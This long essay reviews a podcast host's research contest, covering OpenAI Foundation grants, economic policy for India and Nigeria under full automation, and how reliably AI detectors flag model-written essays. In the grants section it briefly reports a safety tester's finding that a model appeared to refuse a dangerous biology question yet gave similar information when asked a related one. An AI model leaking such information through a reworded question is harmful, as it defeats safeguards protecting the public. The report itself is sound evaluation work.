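The Foundation's grants started small. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, nearly all of it from a fund for American community groups. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of $40.5 million for 208 groups and a later $9.5 million for other groups. The groups could spend the money as they liked.

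In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, as the beginning of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, along with work on jobs and communities. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). It had announced these larger programs:

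- $100 million for research that uses AI to find treatments for Alzheimer's disease, announced in April.
- More than $130 million for AI resilience, which covers pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The Foundation was still finalizing these grants when it announced them.
- More than $125 million for public health data, described by Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*. One project will publish records from failed drug programs so that other researchers can learn from them.
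- $50 million for 163 community organizations, listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).
- A $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities improve public services with AI.

A billion dollars in eight months is $1.5 billion a year, or about 0.9% of the stake's value at the end of 2025. American law requires most private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, but at that rate it would pay out over $8 billion a year. As a new organization, it has good reasons to start slowly, including the difficulty of selling its shares, but it would have to give twelve times as much to reach the $18 billion a year that Patel's question implies.

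The plan written with ChatGPT criticized the choice of Alzheimer's because drug companies would already earn a fortune from an effective treatment. It made an exception for things that companies have little reason to pay for, such as open datasets. The health data program fits that exception well. Mahajan and Trefethen give almost the same justification for it, that no single institution has enough incentive to create some of the most valuable data.

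The Foundation's closeness to OpenAI can cause a different problem when the Foundation funds people whose job is to criticize the company. It gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that looks for new outbreaks by reading all the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. Another part of SecureBio tests whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone make a biological weapon. An employee involved in the grant noted that the Foundation and the company have almost identical boards, and worried that the testers might gradually become more lenient without anyone asking them to.

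The evidence so far is reassuring, but it comes from one case. In April 2026, while the grant was still undecided, SecureBio published its assessment of GPT-5.5. It reported that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave much the same information when answering a related one. The employee's larger concern was that OpenAI might cite the grant as proof that it was acting responsibly, and so avoid more costly precautions. Pannu's lamps could create the same problem on a larger scale if labs decided that cleaner air made their own safeguards less important.

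The Foundation has already adopted part of Pannu's reasoning. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder who moved to the Foundation, gives priority to defenses that work against any germ, and lists indoor air cleaning among them. But he does not set aside a specific sum for air cleaning, and the purchase commitments she proposes would alone take $15 billion of the $25 billion the Foundation has promised for disease and resilience together.

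## Question four: what countries outside the AI supply chain should do

Patel's fourth question was what the leaders of India and Nigeria should do if AI makes their workers' labor far less valuable. Workers are the largest economic asset of both countries, and neither country has a leading AI lab or can make the most advanced chips.

### How poor countries could fall behind

Before the contest, Patel and the economist Philip Trammell had written about this problem in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They note that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. A rich country needs new technology to grow, while a poor one can import existing machines and methods that make its underused workers more productive. If machines can replace the workers, this advantage disappears. They expect catch-up growth to slow or end, leaving a country's relative income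 to depend mostly on how much capital it started with.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), models how AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Its two countries differ only in productivity. Each makes goods with workers, ordinary capital and robots, which include AI software and can do the workers' jobs. When robots improve, the rich country gains more because its high wages had already led companies to use more of them. Investors then move capital out of the poor country, and its output falls for a time. Alonso and colleagues also find that if robots replace only unskilled workers, a country with many such workers may lose permanently because its exports buy fewer imports.

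The World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020), an article on the same model, advises developing countries to raise productivity and improve workers' skills. In the second-prize essay, Ege Erdil assumes that AI replaces skilled workers too, in which case skills would help much less.

### Erdil's advice

Erdil first advises leaders to "do nothing and ignore populist pressures to take radical actions". People dislike losing their jobs to technology, and full automation would put everyone out of work, so he expects governments to respond irrationally. He thinks very few will do better than one that simply avoids big mistakes.

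He then explains what good policy would look like. A country's output depends on its natural resources, its physical capital, the skills of its people, and its total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from given amounts of the other three. Once AI does all the work, people's skills no longer matter. Capital can cross borders more easily than workers can, and Erdil expects it to go where productivity is high and resources are plentiful. A government should therefore make its country a productive and safe place to invest. He recommends four kinds of policy:

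- Stop obstructing automation. The government would loosen laws on occupational licensing, liability, data protection and intellectual property, end wage and price controls, and break up unions that protect people from AI competition. It would hold AIs and people to the same safety standards.
- Provide political and legal stability, so that investors trust the government not to seize their property or suddenly outlaw their business.
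- Encourage investment by cutting or abolishing taxes on capital gains and corporate income, speeding up permits, and removing controls on interest rates, currency exchange and the movement of capital.
- Repair the industries that AI needs. His example is Nigeria's electricity grid, whose failures he blames on government restrictions that distort prices.

Erdil thinks a country that did all this could catch up without any AI companies of its own. Today's leading labs and chipmakers rely on skilled staff and accumulated know-how, and they would be automating both.

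Erdil doubts that this will happen. He considers India and Nigeria too dysfunctional for such reforms, and the United States and China already do better on most of these measures. His remaining hope is that the leading countries will make mistakes, such as outlawing automation in important industries or delaying data centers. He points out that the best farming economies were not the best industrial ones, so today's rich countries may be bad at managing AI.

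### Why productivity would matter more

A textbook growth model illustrates why Erdil expects policy to have larger effects after automation. The model is not from his essay. Suppose a country's output is

Y = A × K^α × F^(1 − α)

Here A is productivity, K is capital, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. F stands for whatever people cannot accumulate, which is mainly labor today and would be land and natural resources after full automation. Each unit of capital earns αY/K. Investors keep adding capital until this falls to r, the return they can get elsewhere, so K ends up at αY/r. Substituting that into the first equation gives

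Y = A^(1/(1 − α)) × (α/r)^(α/(1 − α)) × F

Higher productivity raises output directly and also attracts capital, which raises output again. The larger capital's share, the stronger this second effect.

| Capital's share (α) | Output if productivity doubles | Output if productivity falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times as high | 14% lower |
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 19% lower |
| 0.8 | 32 times as high | 41% lower |
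| 0.9 | 1,024 times as high | 65% lower |

Erdil puts capital's share at about 30% today. Trammell and Patel give a historical range of 20% to 40% for developed countries and expect the share to approach 100% once labor no longer limits production. At exactly 100% the formula breaks down, because productivity then determines the economy's permanent growth rate. Suppose a country reinvests 30% of its output and loses 10% of its capital to wear each year. Its economy grows by 5% a year if each unit of capital produces half a unit of output annually, and by 20% if it produces a whole unit.

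The model also implies that the default could be very bad for a poor country. A country half as productive as its rival produces 37% as much from the same labor or land if the capital share is 0.3, but only 3% as much if the share is 0.8. Erdil is more hopeful, writing that a mediocre country that avoids big blunders will probably end up in a much better relative position because the leading countries may make worse mistakes. In the model, those mistakes would have to be very large to close the gap. At a share of 0.8, a rich country that lost 10% of its productivity would still produce about 19 times as much as one that started out half as productive.

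### Why Patel chose the essay

Patel liked the essay because its advice was ordinary. He found its "grounded and timeless" answer more contrarian than the elaborate schemes other entrants had proposed, and more likely to work. One entry suggested that countries in the middle should blackmail the United States and China by threatening to destroy their chip factories and data centers with nuclear weapons. Nigeria has no nuclear weapons, and although India does, it would be threatening two countries that could destroy it, over income it had not yet lost.

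The research group Forethought has discussed a similar bargain more carefully. The United States would bind itself to respect other nations' sovereignty, even after superintelligence let it outgrow them. In return, they would cooperate economically, leave American data centers alone and not threaten nuclear war. Forethought recognizes that the United States might refuse to give up so much control irrevocably.

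Patel was an angel investor in Mechanize, a startup co-founded by Erdil, the second-prize winner. He had disclosed this in April 2025 in *AGI is still 30 years away*, but his announcement of the contest results named the company without mentioning his investment. A $6,000 prize could hardly affect the value of Mechanize, though entrants might reasonably have wanted to know about the investment.

Erdil had a stake in the subject too, since Mechanize's stated aim was to automate all work. The company was worth a great deal by the summer. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* describes Google's talks to hire some of its staff and license its technology, and IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September that the deal was complete. By late November, Erdil was a researcher at Google DeepMind. He recommends in his essay that governments make it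 easier to sell what Mechanize was building. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

A reader complained that the essay neither argued for full automation nor said when to expect it. Elsewhere, Erdil said in April 2025 that he expected full automation in 2045 or later, and by November 2026 his median date was 2040. He told Patel he expected that AIs in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. He doubts that AI research will speed itself up very much without more computing power and data.

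If Erdil's median is right, India and Nigeria have about 14 more years in which their workers matter economically. An economy growing at 7% a year expands 2.6-fold in that time. A leader who gave up ordinary catch-up growth to prepare for full automation would lose a lot, so the best policies work both before and after it.

### What past reforms achieved

One reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site wrote that governments all over the world had tried Erdil's policies, which nearly always failed. Another named Argentina, where the military dictatorship opened up the economy after 1976 and Carlos Menem's government privatized and deregulated in the 1990s. A severe crisis followed in 2001. But Menem's government had also fixed the peso at one US dollar, and Argentina had borrowed heavily in dollars. Many economists blame the crisis largely on those two decisions, neither of which is on Erdil's list.

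A wider comparison is more favorable to him. *The Washington Consensus Works* (Grier and Grier, 2021) examined 49 cases from 1970 to 2015 in which a country made a large and lasting move toward secure property, open trade and lighter regulation. Ten years later, these countries were on average 16% richer than they would otherwise have been. The average includes failures, and governments don't choose the timing of reforms at random, so the true effect could be smaller.

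Even taken at face value, a 16% gain is modest next to Erdil's claim that a reformed country would be "transformed". If the whole gain came from higher productivity, the growth model implies that productivity rose by about 11%, at a capital share of 0.3. At a share of 0.8, the same reforms would raise output by 68%, about four times as much as they do today. This supports Erdil's reasoning, but a typical reform would still fall far short of the 32-fold gain in the table.

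India may have more room to improve than most countries. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2009) estimates that Indian manufacturing would be 40% to 60% more productive if capital and workers were spread across its factories as efficiently as in the United States. A 50% productivity gain across the whole economy would multiply output by 1.8 if capital's share of income were 0.3, and by 7.6 if it were 0.8. But to get the full gain, a government would have to remove nearly every cause of the inefficiency, including some that economists have not identified.

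### Whether these governments could do it

Erdil's pessimism depends on a brief remark about "governments with poor track records such as India and Nigeria". A reader objected that he gave evidence only for Nigeria, citing its grid and a military plot against President Bola Tinubu in September 2025. The reader compared Erdil's India to an NPC, a background character in a video game who makes no decisions. The reader also listed India's successes, including its national instant-payment system, UPI, a cheap and successful space program, and 60% of the world's vaccine production during the pandemic.

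These achievements show that India can build things, but Erdil's reforms mostly require a government to take protections away from people who will fight to keep them. India's record of doing that is mixed. In 1991 it began dismantling the License Raj, under which companies needed official permission to open or expand a factory. *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) found that industries then grew faster in states whose labor laws favored employers. This history is good evidence for Erdil's policies and against his claim that India cannot adopt them.

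India still carries out reforms of the kind Erdil wants, but more recent ones have been slow or reversed. Narendra Modi's government passed three laws in 2020 to open up farm markets, and repealed them in 2021 after a year of protests by farmers. Parliament also voted in 2020 to let companies with fewer than 300 workers dismiss people without government permission, raising the limit from 100, but the change took effect only in November 2025.

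Nigeria's government has also made drastic changes of the kind Erdil regards it as incapable of making. In 2023 Tinubu ended a costly fuel subsidy and let the market set the value of the naira, which is close to what Erdil recommends on currency controls. In 2024 the electricity regulator more than tripled the price for customers with the most reliable supply, so that power companies could cover their costs.

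They also illustrate an objection that two readers raised. Erdil wants political stability, but also wants governments to break unions and end wage protections just as machines take people's jobs. In Nigeria, inflation passed 30% after the reforms, and large protests over the cost of living broke out in August 2024. Tinubu's government survived, but full automation would cause far greater losses than a rise in fuel prices. Erdil predicts this anger himself, yet he offers the losers nothing for accepting his program, and investors would have reason to doubt that a later government would keep the program.

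### Who would receive the gains

The same readers expected foreign companies to build automated enclaves and take the profits home. The growth model partly supports this expectation. If the capital share is 0.8 and all the investors are foreign, $80 of every $100 of output belongs to people abroad. The other $20 goes to owners of land and natural resources, and citizens who own neither get nothing. Taxes on capital could give these citizens a share, but Erdil would cut or abolish them.

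Erdil's own work with Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, the other founders of Mechanize, depends on such a share. In *Life after work* (2025), they accept that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to survive, but they still expect most people to be much better off, because people also receive income from investments, rent and government payments. Rich countries already spend 15% to 35% of their output on social programs, and this percentage has tended to rise as countries grew richer.

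Barnett and colleagues offer this reassurance "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which excludes most people in India and Nigeria. They give the example of Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens live very well on what the state pays them. But the Qatari state funds those payments with gas it owns. Nigerians would be in a similar position only if they owned the robots, or if their government could tax whoever did.

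A land tax can raise money without driving investors away. Trammell and Patel point out that landlords cannot move their land abroad, and taxing land does not reduce its supply. In the illustration above, suppose output rose from $100 before the reforms to $3,200 after productivity doubled. Landowners and resource owners would then receive $640, and a 50% tax on that income would raise $320, more than three times the country's former output. So a country can combine low taxes on capital with widely shared gains, but only if the government adds a tax that Erdil doesn't mention and the reforms work extremely well.

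The base for such a tax might be small. Natural resources earn only about 5% of world income today, according to Trammell and Patel. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), Korinek and Stiglitz expect new technology to reduce the need for natural resources as well as labor, which could lower the price of what many poor countries export.

Low capital taxes also work best for a country whose rivals don't have them. If investors earn 5% a year and put all of it into the lower-taxed of two equal countries, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. If they earn 100%, Trammell and Patel calculate, it takes at most a year. Every government would then feel pressure to cut its rate, and if they all did, they would lose revenue without gaining an advantage. Trammell and Patel therefore want a global tax on capital,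 though they admit countries may never agree on one. Patel can support this tax and still praise Erdil, because a country acting alone may still do best by keeping its taxes low.

### What stays scarce

Another reader thought Erdil had overlooked industries where customers want people, places or prestige. New Zealand buys more professional services from abroad than it sells, so it would gain if AI made them cheap. It also earns a lot from tourism, which might grow if people elsewhere had more money and free time.

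India could lose through trade while New Zealand gains, because it is one of the largest exporters of software and back-office services, which AI can increasingly provide. Its tourist industry is small for a country of more than 1.4 billion people. Sales of status goods can grow only so far, since the goods lose their appeal when they become common. Income from tourism and status goods could support a small country, or a few regions of a large one.

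Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, makes the same point more generally. In a June interview with Reed (2026), he suggested that governments ask what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant. He wants countries to gain a hold on something AI companies need, or on the industries that use AI, and trade it for access to the best models and a share of the profits. In *The Delhi Gap*, Leicht also warns that most of these governments are waiting for accidents or job losses to convince them to act, and that by then it will be far too late. This is a serious problem for Erdil's baseline, because a country that does nothing gains nothing to trade.

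### The case for protected industry

12 Grams of Carbon, the blog that attributed the labs' profits to scarce computing, gives almost the opposite advice to Erdil's. It recommends the method Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China used to catch up with richer countries. A government using it keeps foreign companies out with tariffs or bans, helps its own companies copy foreign technology, and makes them compete abroad so that it does not protect failing companies forever. The blogger says the method mostly failed in India, Africa and parts of Latin America because corrupt officials would not abandon companies that performed badly.

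For AI, the government would penalize the use of foreign models and chips and subsidize several domestic labs. The blogger expects software to be the easy part, since a lab can distill foreign models. Electricity, raw materials and chip factories are harder. But a country needs a strong position in only one part of the supply chain, such as memory chips, or just land and favorable rules for data centers.

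For India, he proposes subsidies for two or three more chip factories, a ban or high tariff on foreign models in government work, generous pay to bring back Indian AI researchers from abroad, and far more electricity. Officials would choose labs on technical merit and cut them off if they missed fixed targets. For Nigeria, about which he says he knows much less, he proposes fighting corruption first, then repairing the grid and ports, controlling the smuggling of rare metals, and ending support for protected companies that don't deliver.

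Research on South Korea gives this approach some support. *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025) studies the country's 1973–1979 drive to build up heavy industry, chemicals and electronics. The chosen industries grew faster than others during the drive, and they and their customers continued to benefit after it ended. Today South Korea is firmly in the AI supply chain through Samsung and SK Hynix, as *Will the AI economy create a permanent underclass?* observes. But Lane's study measures the effects on the favored industries. It is harder to establish whether the whole country gained more than it spent.

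Korean shipyards and steel mills could also sell abroad while they were still learning, because their wages were low. An Indian lab has no comparable advantage. A foreign customer can switch to a better model in minutes, and the leading models improve every few months. If the government makes Indian businesses use a weaker model, they become less productive in everything they do. In the growth model, policies that made the whole economy 10% less productive would reduce output by 14% at today's capital share and by 41% at a share of 0.8. The blogger would limit his ban to government work and let labs use foreign models for training data, which makes the damage much smaller.

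Two other entrants looked for parts of the industry that a poor country could enter sooner. Amuda (2026), in *How the Global South Can Enter the AI Value Chain*, argues that Nigeria does not need a leading model and should start by building datasets and benchmarks, adapting existing models and running them for users. This work costs little compared with a chip factory, but many other countries can do it too, so it may earn little. Moon, in *Skip the Frontier*, says countries should aim to be the first to deploy whatever technology follows today's supply chain instead of trying to copy that chain, though it is difficult to know in advance what that technology will be.

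### What India and Nigeria have tried

By 2026 India was using parts of both approaches. In 2024 the government approved an AI program worth about $1.25 billion, which pays for computing that researchers and startups can rent cheaply. Tata was building a chip factory at Dholera with Taiwan's PSMC, and the American company Micron had a chip-packaging plant at Sanand. An Indian lab, Sarvam, had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights. But in February 2026 the government also did what Erdil would advise by offering foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to the world from Indian data centers.

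Nigeria had done less. Its government drafted a national AI strategy in 2024, and in 2025 it released N-ATLAS, an open model for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. This is closer to Amuda's plan than to the other two. The model will be of limited use to people without electricity, who make up about half the population of sub-Saharan Africa.

The research supports broad reform more than protecting AI companies, mainly because a chip factory or a lab has to keep up with fast-moving rivals. None of this research comes from an economy without human labor, so Erdil's larger claims remain extrapolations. India can afford to try some of both, and it can offer data centers a tax holiday while supporting its own chip industry. Nigeria has less money and a more urgent need. Erdil and the blogger disagree about tariffs, taxes and unions, but both tell Nigeria to fix its power supply,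 which would also make its workers more productive for as long as their work still matters.

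## Whether AI could have answered the questions

Patel chose these four questions partly because language models had answered them badly. He wrote, without giving examples, that a model answering such an ambiguous question might name five plausible answers but lack the "context and taste" to find the crucial factor and work out its implications.

Checking whether a model misses the crucial factor is much harder than checking whether it can list plausible answers, because someone has to know what that factor is, and Patel deliberately picked questions he couldn't answer himself. Some of them may not have a single crucial factor. For example, progress under RL probably stayed fast for several reasons. 12 Grams of Carbon answered that question by first denying that forecasters had missed any one thing, then listing five improvements outside RL, from more pretraining compute to better-designed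 coding tools. The blogger's one-sentence summary was that forecasters had underestimated human ingenuity, which he or she admitted was "a bit of a cop-out". People also give the kind of answer Patel complains about, and it may be the right kind for this question.

### Four hundred theses from one model

Ethan Fast, who also published an answer to the RL question, tested how well a model could answer the questions. He asked GPT-5.4 ten times for ten theses on each question, which gave him 100 theses per question and 400 in all. He then had GPT-5.4 compare the theses in pairs and ranked them by the results. Claude Opus 4.7 grouped theses that made much the same point into 19 to 21 clusters per question.

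Judges usually find it easier to say which of two theses is better than to score 100 of them consistently. But 100 theses make 4,950 pairs, and comparing them all at a minute each would take a person more than 80 hours, so giving the job to a model is appealing.

With about 20 clusters per question, each idea turned up five times on average, although the number of clusters depends on how finely Claude divided the answers. Twenty plausible answers is four times as many as Patel mentioned, which makes choosing among them more important. If one cluster contained the crucial factor, someone picking at random would find it 5% of the time.

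Fast concluded, roughly, that models find the things an answer has to take into account, such as distillation or the cost of switching providers, but not the idea that explains which of them matter and how they fit together. He got a better result from GPT-5.5 Pro, so at least part of the weakness was specific to GPT-5.4.

The ranking is the least reliable step, because GPT-5.4 was judging its own work. A model without the taste to write a good thesis may also fail to recognize one, so its best idea could have ended up in the middle of the list. Similarly, in The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* (2026), ChatGPT rated the AI-written entries very highly, while a critic's first impression was that they were not slop but "not especially good" either.

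Fast's verdict that the frame is missing is one person's judgment, and he knew that a model had written everything he was reading. He did not mix the model's theses with people's and show them to readers who couldn't tell which were which. Asking for ten theses also encourages a list, which is what Patel was complaining about. Someone who asked for one answer and then spent an afternoon objecting to it might have got something better.

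It is also not obvious what the theses should be compared with. Patel received about 600 essays, an average of 150 per question, and published the best three. A model that falls short of those three may still do better than most entrants. Patel could have tested this by adding a few model-written essays to the entries, with the names removed, and seeing how far they got.

### How the theses compare with the winning essays

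Some of Fast's clusters overlap with the four assets that Michael Li, who won third prize, thinks a lab could own. One reader had already noticed the overlap without using clusters, writing that AI usually suggests reward data and forward-deployed integration when asked how a lab can keep rivals out. But Patel had picked the essay for its subway analogy, so in Fast's terms Li won for his frame, even though his factors were common.

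Pannu's plan to end airborne disease and Erdil's pro-growth policies are harder to find among the clusters. That is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 never produced them, because each cluster name covers about five theses, and one on clean air could be grouped under a broader name. Neither idea was obscure. Pannu works with an organization that promotes far-UVC lamps, and economists have argued about policies like Erdil's for decades. Pannu added an order of steps with a budget for each, which nobody would expect in a thesis. Erdil added a reason why familiar policies would matter more after automation.

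Overlap with the clusters doesn't show that a model wrote an essay. Several answers that 12 Grams of Carbon published match Fast's clusters too. Models learn from what people write, so a model is likely to produce ideas that many people have had.

The closest evidence on how much AI improves an essay comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined nearly 7,500 applications to one American master's program from 2020 to 2025. By 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, although the program prohibited it. The researchers had a language model grade every essay and weighted its grades to match the opinions of five admissions officers. Grammar, style and clarity improved a lot after ChatGPT appeared. Substance, which included how well an essay answered the prompt,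 improved less, and part of that improvement began before ChatGPT.

This fits Patel's view that models are better at producing fluent text than at deciding what to say. But an admissions essay is mostly about the applicant's own life, where a model has little to contribute, so it is only loosely comparable to an argument about AI economics. The applicants also used the models available when they applied, which was 2025 at the latest.

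### The dispute over the third essay

When Patel published the winning essays, several readers accused Li of using AI to write his. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, one called it "obvious Claude slop". Another said it seemed clearly AI-written and quoted a passage in which Li asks when labs make money and then dismisses this as the wrong question. A third imagined Li asking ChatGPT for an analogy with some real numbers in it.

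Another reader linked to a result from Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and said it more or less confirmed the suspicion. The comment did not include the score. The reader acknowledged that such programs sometimes flag human writing, and guessed that Li had started with a novel idea that a model then spoiled by stretching it to 1,000 words.

The allegation is unproven, and neither Li nor Patel appears to have answered it publicly. Even if it is true, Li may not have broken a rule, since Patel allowed language models for research and set no rule on drafting. Patel's remark about unsatisfying answers explained why he chose the questions, though some entrants may have taken it as a hint not to let a model write the essay.

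Readers' confidence that they can spot AI writing is weak evidence that they can. Isley and colleagues asked the five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them probably by AI. The officers would have rated an AI essay as more likely to be AI than a human essay about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with more practice can do much better. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* (2026) mentions a study in which a panel of experts was almost always right. Many of Patel's readers use language models every day, so their accuracy may be closer to the experts' than to the admissions officers', but nobody has tested them.

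The admissions officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues controlled for the essays' measured quality and whether AI had written them. On a six-point scale, essays that an officer considered very likely to be AI-written scored about half a point lower than those considered very likely to be human-written. Readers who decided early that Li had used a model may also have judged his argument more harshly.

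### How often detectors are wrong

A detector can wrongly flag a text that a person wrote, which is a false alarm, or miss a text that a model wrote. To measure false alarms, researchers usually count how much writing the detector flags from before ChatGPT, when almost nobody could have used AI.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 passages written before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, résumés and extracts from novels, and on matching passages written by four AI models. On medium and long texts, Pangram almost never flagged human writing as AI or missed AI writing. It was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI writing. The choice of detector matters a great deal, since BFI's summary of the research, also titled *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025),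 reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human texts.

Tests from 2026 gave similar results for Pangram. Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 established writers, a third of them bloggers. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used 200 human-written texts from a standard collection for testing detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used 306 abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. The table also includes the pre-ChatGPT admissions essays and results for GPTZero, a rival detector.

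| Test | Human texts | False alarms, Pangram | False alarms, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | 0 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 mixed texts | 0 | 0 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0 | 0 |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% |

Pangram raised no false alarms on the 1,001 human texts in the first three tests. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of that result, so the rate is probably lower for texts like these. The estimate is rough, because the tests used different versions of Pangram and several passages came from the same authors.

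The figures also depend on what counts as a flag. Pangram can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" texts as flagged, false alarms rose to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays. Each applicant submitted several essays, so between 6% and 12% of pre-ChatGPT applicants had at least one essay flagged.

Detectors also give conflicting results. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, and the comparison can't show which detector was right. But anyone who wants to accuse a writer based on Pangram's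 result could at least run another detector first.

### False alarms among 600 essays

Even a small error rate can produce false accusations in a large contest. If people had written all 600 entries in Patel's contest themselves, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about six of them. At 0.1%, it would probably flag one or none. If Patel had also counted "mixed" results, the rates from the admissions essays imply between 8 and 17 false flags.

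How far to trust a flag also depends on how many entrants really used a model. Let π be the share of essays that a model drafted, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false alarm rate. The proportion of flags that are correct is then

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of model-drafted essays.

| Share of essays a model drafted | Correct flags, f = 1% | Correct flags, f = 0.1% |
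|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 95% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 30% | 97% | over 99% |

In the top row, the detector flags about 11 of the 12 model-drafted essays and wrongly flags about 6 of the other 588, so more than a third of the flagged essays were not drafted by a model. Nobody has published an estimate of π for Patel's contest.

However, the reader who tested Li's essay was not screening 600 entries. If people wrote all three winning essays and a reader checks only those, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 3% at a 1% error rate and 0.3% at a 0.1% rate. By this calculation, the Pangram result is stronger evidence than the figure of six in 600 suggests.

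The detector's result may not be fully independent of readers' earlier impression that the essay sounded like AI, because a detector may respond to some of the same features of style. Karr and colleagues found that texts with many long words and a lot of academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores, though their sample for this mixed human and AI writing. The false alarm rate for human essays that already sound like AI could therefore be higher than the average rate in these tests, but nobody has measured it.

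### Who supplied the idea

Even a correct flag from an AI detector would not show whether a model can find the crucial idea, which is the subject of Patel's claim, because detectors respond to wording. If a writer works out an argument alone and then asks a model to improve the prose, the result may look to a detector much like an essay written entirely by a model.

Karr and colleagues gave abstracts by human researchers to Gemini 3 Flash and asked it to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80% of those from 2023–2025. When Gemini wrote a new abstract from the full article, Pangram flagged about 97%. The experiment shows that many flagged texts can have a human author in the sense that matters for Patel's claim. It doesn't show that correcting a few commas will set off a detector, because the instructions required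 at least some changes and allowed a thorough rewrite.

GPTZero treats the two cases alike by design, since its "AI written" label covers human text that AI has rewritten. Jabarian and Imas hope that future detectors will identify the stage at which a writer used a model. Until then, a result like the one the reader posted could mean that the detector raised a false alarm, that Li wrote the essay and a model polished it, or that Li came up with the subway idea and a model did the rest. The essay would count against Patel's claim about models only if a model had also come up with the subway idea. In that case, Patel would have given a prize to the kind of answer he had called unsatisfying.

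A flag from an AI detector is stronger evidence of AI writing than a clean result is of human writing. Epoch AI showed three models five passages by an author and asked them to write something new in the same style. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero missed 10% and 11% of these imitations, although both caught nearly everything the models wrote from a simple request. Blog writing was easier to catch than scientific writing, and Pangram missed only 4 of 99 imitation blog passages.

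Writers can also pay for "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. Jabarian and Imas found in 2025 that one called StealthGPT hardly affected Pangram. A year later, Karr and colleagues ran AI-written abstracts through another, Undetectable AI, and more than 96% got past both Pangram and GPTZero. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense. With such a tool available, a contest that disqualified every flagged essay would miss most of the writers who tried to hide their use of AI, while disqualifying people who had openly used a model to tidy their prose.

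Other competitions faced the same problem in 2026. The Commonwealth Foundation announced the regional winners of its short story prize on May 13, three days after Patel's deadline, and readers soon noticed that several of the stories appeared to be AI-written. The blog Experimental History received 68 entries for its own competition. Its *Blog Jamboree 2026* (2026) explains that the blog's author ran all potential winners through Pangram for the first time, and that Pangram rated every eventual winner as entirely human-written.

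It makes sense to check only potential winners. With ten finalists and a 1% error rate, an organizer would expect one false alarm in every ten contests, and would have time to investigate it properly. Karr and colleagues recommend asking for drafts, revision histories and the author's own account of the work. An early draft or a page of notes might show who thought of the subway, which no detector can do.

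## Whether an essay contest finds a good researcher

Patel expected a job ad for a research collaborator to bring in about 1,000 résumés, which would tell him little about how well the applicants could think. So he asked people to do a small piece of the job. Because he chose questions he could not answer, a good essay might be useful to him even if he never hired its author.

The contest probably gave Patel more to read than the résumés would have. At 250 words a minute, reading 600 essays of 1,000 words takes about 40 hours, while reading 1,000 résumés at a minute each takes about 17. The extra time is worthwhile only if an essay is better evidence than a résumé of how well someone will do the job.

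### Questions that a reader can grade

Patel had asked some of his questions months earlier, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's January job advertisement, *Hiring scouts to help me find guests*. They included what India or Nigeria should do if catch-up growth ends, and whether RL could keep improving quickly after the sudden increase in computing power used for it.

Three of the questions that Patel left out of the contest as too hard to judge, and posted separately on April 27, were:

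- What did Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, work out about training coding agents to handle long tasks? They may simply have built more RL tasks, or they may have found something more specific.
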